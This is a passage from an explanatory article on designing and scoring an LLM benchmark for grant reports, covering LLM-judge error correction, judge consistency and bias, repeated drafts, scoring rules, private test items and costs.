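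The evaluator must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from items that people have also graded. With 200 such items, half good and half bad, uncertainty about the judge's error rates alone produces a margin of error of about 6.7 points. Having people grade 200 randomly chosen items, without using the judge, would give a margin of 6.8 points. The judge's thousands of extra verdicts would therefore add almost nothing to the precision of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human grading alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

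Other methods make better use of the same human grades. One starts with the human pass rate on the sample and adds some or all of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full test and the sample. If people passed 58% of the sample, and the judge passed 60% of the sample and 62% of the full test, the estimate would be above 58% and at most 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds methods of this kind more precise than the 1978 formula.

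No correction for the judge's errors is safe if its accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Suppose model A truly meets 60% of the requirements and model B 55%, but B writes so fluently that the judge catches only 60% of the requirements B misses. The judge then scores B at 67.5% and A at 62%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A's reports gives 67.9% for B and 60% for A, so B appears to lead by about 8 points when it is actually 5 behind.

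In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this with real data. On biology questions, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 when Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3, but 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers. If the judge's error rates prove stable across several models, evaluators can start to reuse them.

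The human-graded sample should come from the test itself, because a judge that does well on one set of replies may do poorly on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on three sets of labelled replies. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Evaluators should also adjust the judge's agreement with human graders for chance. In the legal study, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with the attorneys on 67.7% of items without detecting any faults. GPT-5.4 agreed on 87.4%, with a kappa of 0.715 (where 0 means chance agreement), slightly better than the attorneys agreed with each other.

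### Repeating the grading and the writing

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same text. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, with the usual randomness in their output. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and some others did so only 40% to 50% of the time. These were overall ratings on scales of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Yes-or-no verdicts on narrow requirements should vary less.

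Pencharz and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each plan and used the median score. Another way to reduce variation between runs is to set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

However, a judge can be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more than 95% consistent at temperature 0 but strongly favoured replies in one position. Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. Position doesn't matter when a judge checks one report at a time, but a judge that wrongly accepts rounded figures may still do so on all ten runs.

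Using several different judges can remove some of these errors. If three judges each get 15% of verdicts wrong independently, their majority verdict is wrong about 6% of the time. Real judges share some weaknesses, so the improvement will be smaller, and measuring how much smaller requires human grades. Judges from different companies are a sensible choice because they may share fewer weaknesses.

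The tested model should also write each report more than once, because He and colleagues found large differences in length between runs of the same request. But repeated drafts improve the precision of the overall score less than new requests do. Suppose half of the variance in report scores comes from differences between requests and half from random variation between drafts. Writing five drafts per request would reduce the margin from 3.4 points to 2.6. Writing the same total number of drafts, but one for each of 1,500 requests, would reduce it to 1.5.

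Evaluators shouldn't lower the tested model's temperature just to make its drafts more alike. Miller warns that this can change the average score and increase the differences in score between questions. A lower temperature would also make the test less relevant to people who use the model at its normal settings.

### Choosing how to combine the checks

A model meets every requirement less often as the list gets longer. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it will meet all of them in 60% of reports with ten requirements and 21% of reports with 30, although its average pass rate is 95% in both cases.

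Real results from the legal benchmark show the same pattern. Models were fully correct on 41.8% of questions with six or fewer criteria but only 15.2% of those with 13 or more. Questions with longer rubrics may also be harder, but a designer could lower an all-or-nothing score just by splitting one requirement into three.

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available partial credit on that benchmark. If it met each criterion independently at that rate, with about nine criteria per question, about 23% of its answers would be fully correct. The actual figure was 42.9%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain answers. This correlation between failures widens the margin of error of the average score and increases the number of fully correct answers.

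Judge errors accumulate in all-or-nothing scoring as well. If a judge passes 90% of good items and its errors are independent, a perfect grant report will pass all six judged checks only 53% of the time. The errors seem to accumulate less than this in practice. In the legal study, GPT-5.4 and the attorneys agreed on whether an answer was fully correct for 86.7% of 45 responses.

It makes sense to publish two scores for the grant report. The first, the average pass rate, gives credit for partial success and can still distinguish between weak models. The second can measure how often a report meets every essential requirement, such as correct figures, the reason a school left and the request for money. A report that misses its word limit by 50 words would lose a little credit on the first score, while one with an invented figure would fail the second.

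Pencharz and colleagues also report both a strict score and partial credit. On the strict scale, which runs from 0 to 10, a plan must meet every requirement of the lower levels to reach a higher one. Two plans that miss the same early step might both score 2 on this scale, even if one would otherwise have scored 3 and the other 8, but partial credit gives them different scores.

A test that collects several drafts per request also needs a rule for combining their results. If each draft independently has a 60% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 99% of the time, but all five will succeed only 8% of the time. The first figure is relevant to a user who can read five drafts and choose the best, and the second to an organisation that sends reports out automatically. Designers should choose the rule before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick one that favours their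 own model.

### Reporting by length and missing information

The test should report separate results for each length and for complete and incomplete requests, because a single average can hide a weakness in one of these groups. If longer requests also have more requirements, readers can't tell whether the length or the added requirements caused a drop in performance, so at least some requests should keep the same ten requirements at every length.

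Splitting the results into groups makes each group's result less precise. With three lengths and two levels of completeness, 300 requests leave only 50 in each group, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 points to about 8. The true margin may be larger, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas underestimate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred items. Using the same subjects in all six versions helps, because evaluators can compare a model's 1,000-word and 8,000-word reports on the same project.

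### Keeping the requests hidden

Developers can train on public requests, deliberately or by accident, so most of the test should stay private. Drozdov and colleagues published only five of their 413 questions. In July 2026, NIST announced an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for outsiders to find unfair requirements or mistakes in the fact sheets. Publishing a few complete examples, along with the judge's instructions, would let them check the method without seeing the whole test. Hidden requests are no longer completely hidden once evaluators send them to a company's servers, so designers should replace some of them regularly.

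### Costs and compromises

With five drafts per request, each model would write 1,500 reports, or about 4.5 million words. If three judges each read every report once and checked all six judged requirements together, they would read 13.5 million words per model. Checking each requirement in a separate reading would raise that to 81 million but prevent one verdict from influencing the next.

Human time is probably the greater expense. Each item in the legal benchmark took about four attorney-hours to build, and at that rate 300 requests would take 1,200 hours. If a person needs 20 minutes to read and grade a report, checking the judge on 200 reports takes another 67 hours for each model. A small organisation could start with 100 requests, one draft each and one judge. This smaller test would have a margin of about 6 points for each model, but could still detect large differences.

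The harder compromise is between making the test realistic and making its answers easy to check. The International Network warns that automatic grading can lead designers to measure qualities that machines can score easily rather than the ones they wanted to measure. Maria Osei wants to know whether the project worked and whether to fund it again. Ten requirements cover part of that, but a report could meet them all and still leave her unsure.

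Pencharz and colleagues face the same problem with their laboratory plans. They consider studies of people doing real tasks with a model's help the best evidence, but these are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. A cheaper check for the grant test would be to show people who manage grants a few dozen pairs of reports, without naming the models, and ask which report in each pair they would rather receive. If they often prefer the lower-scoring report, the list of requirements needs to change.
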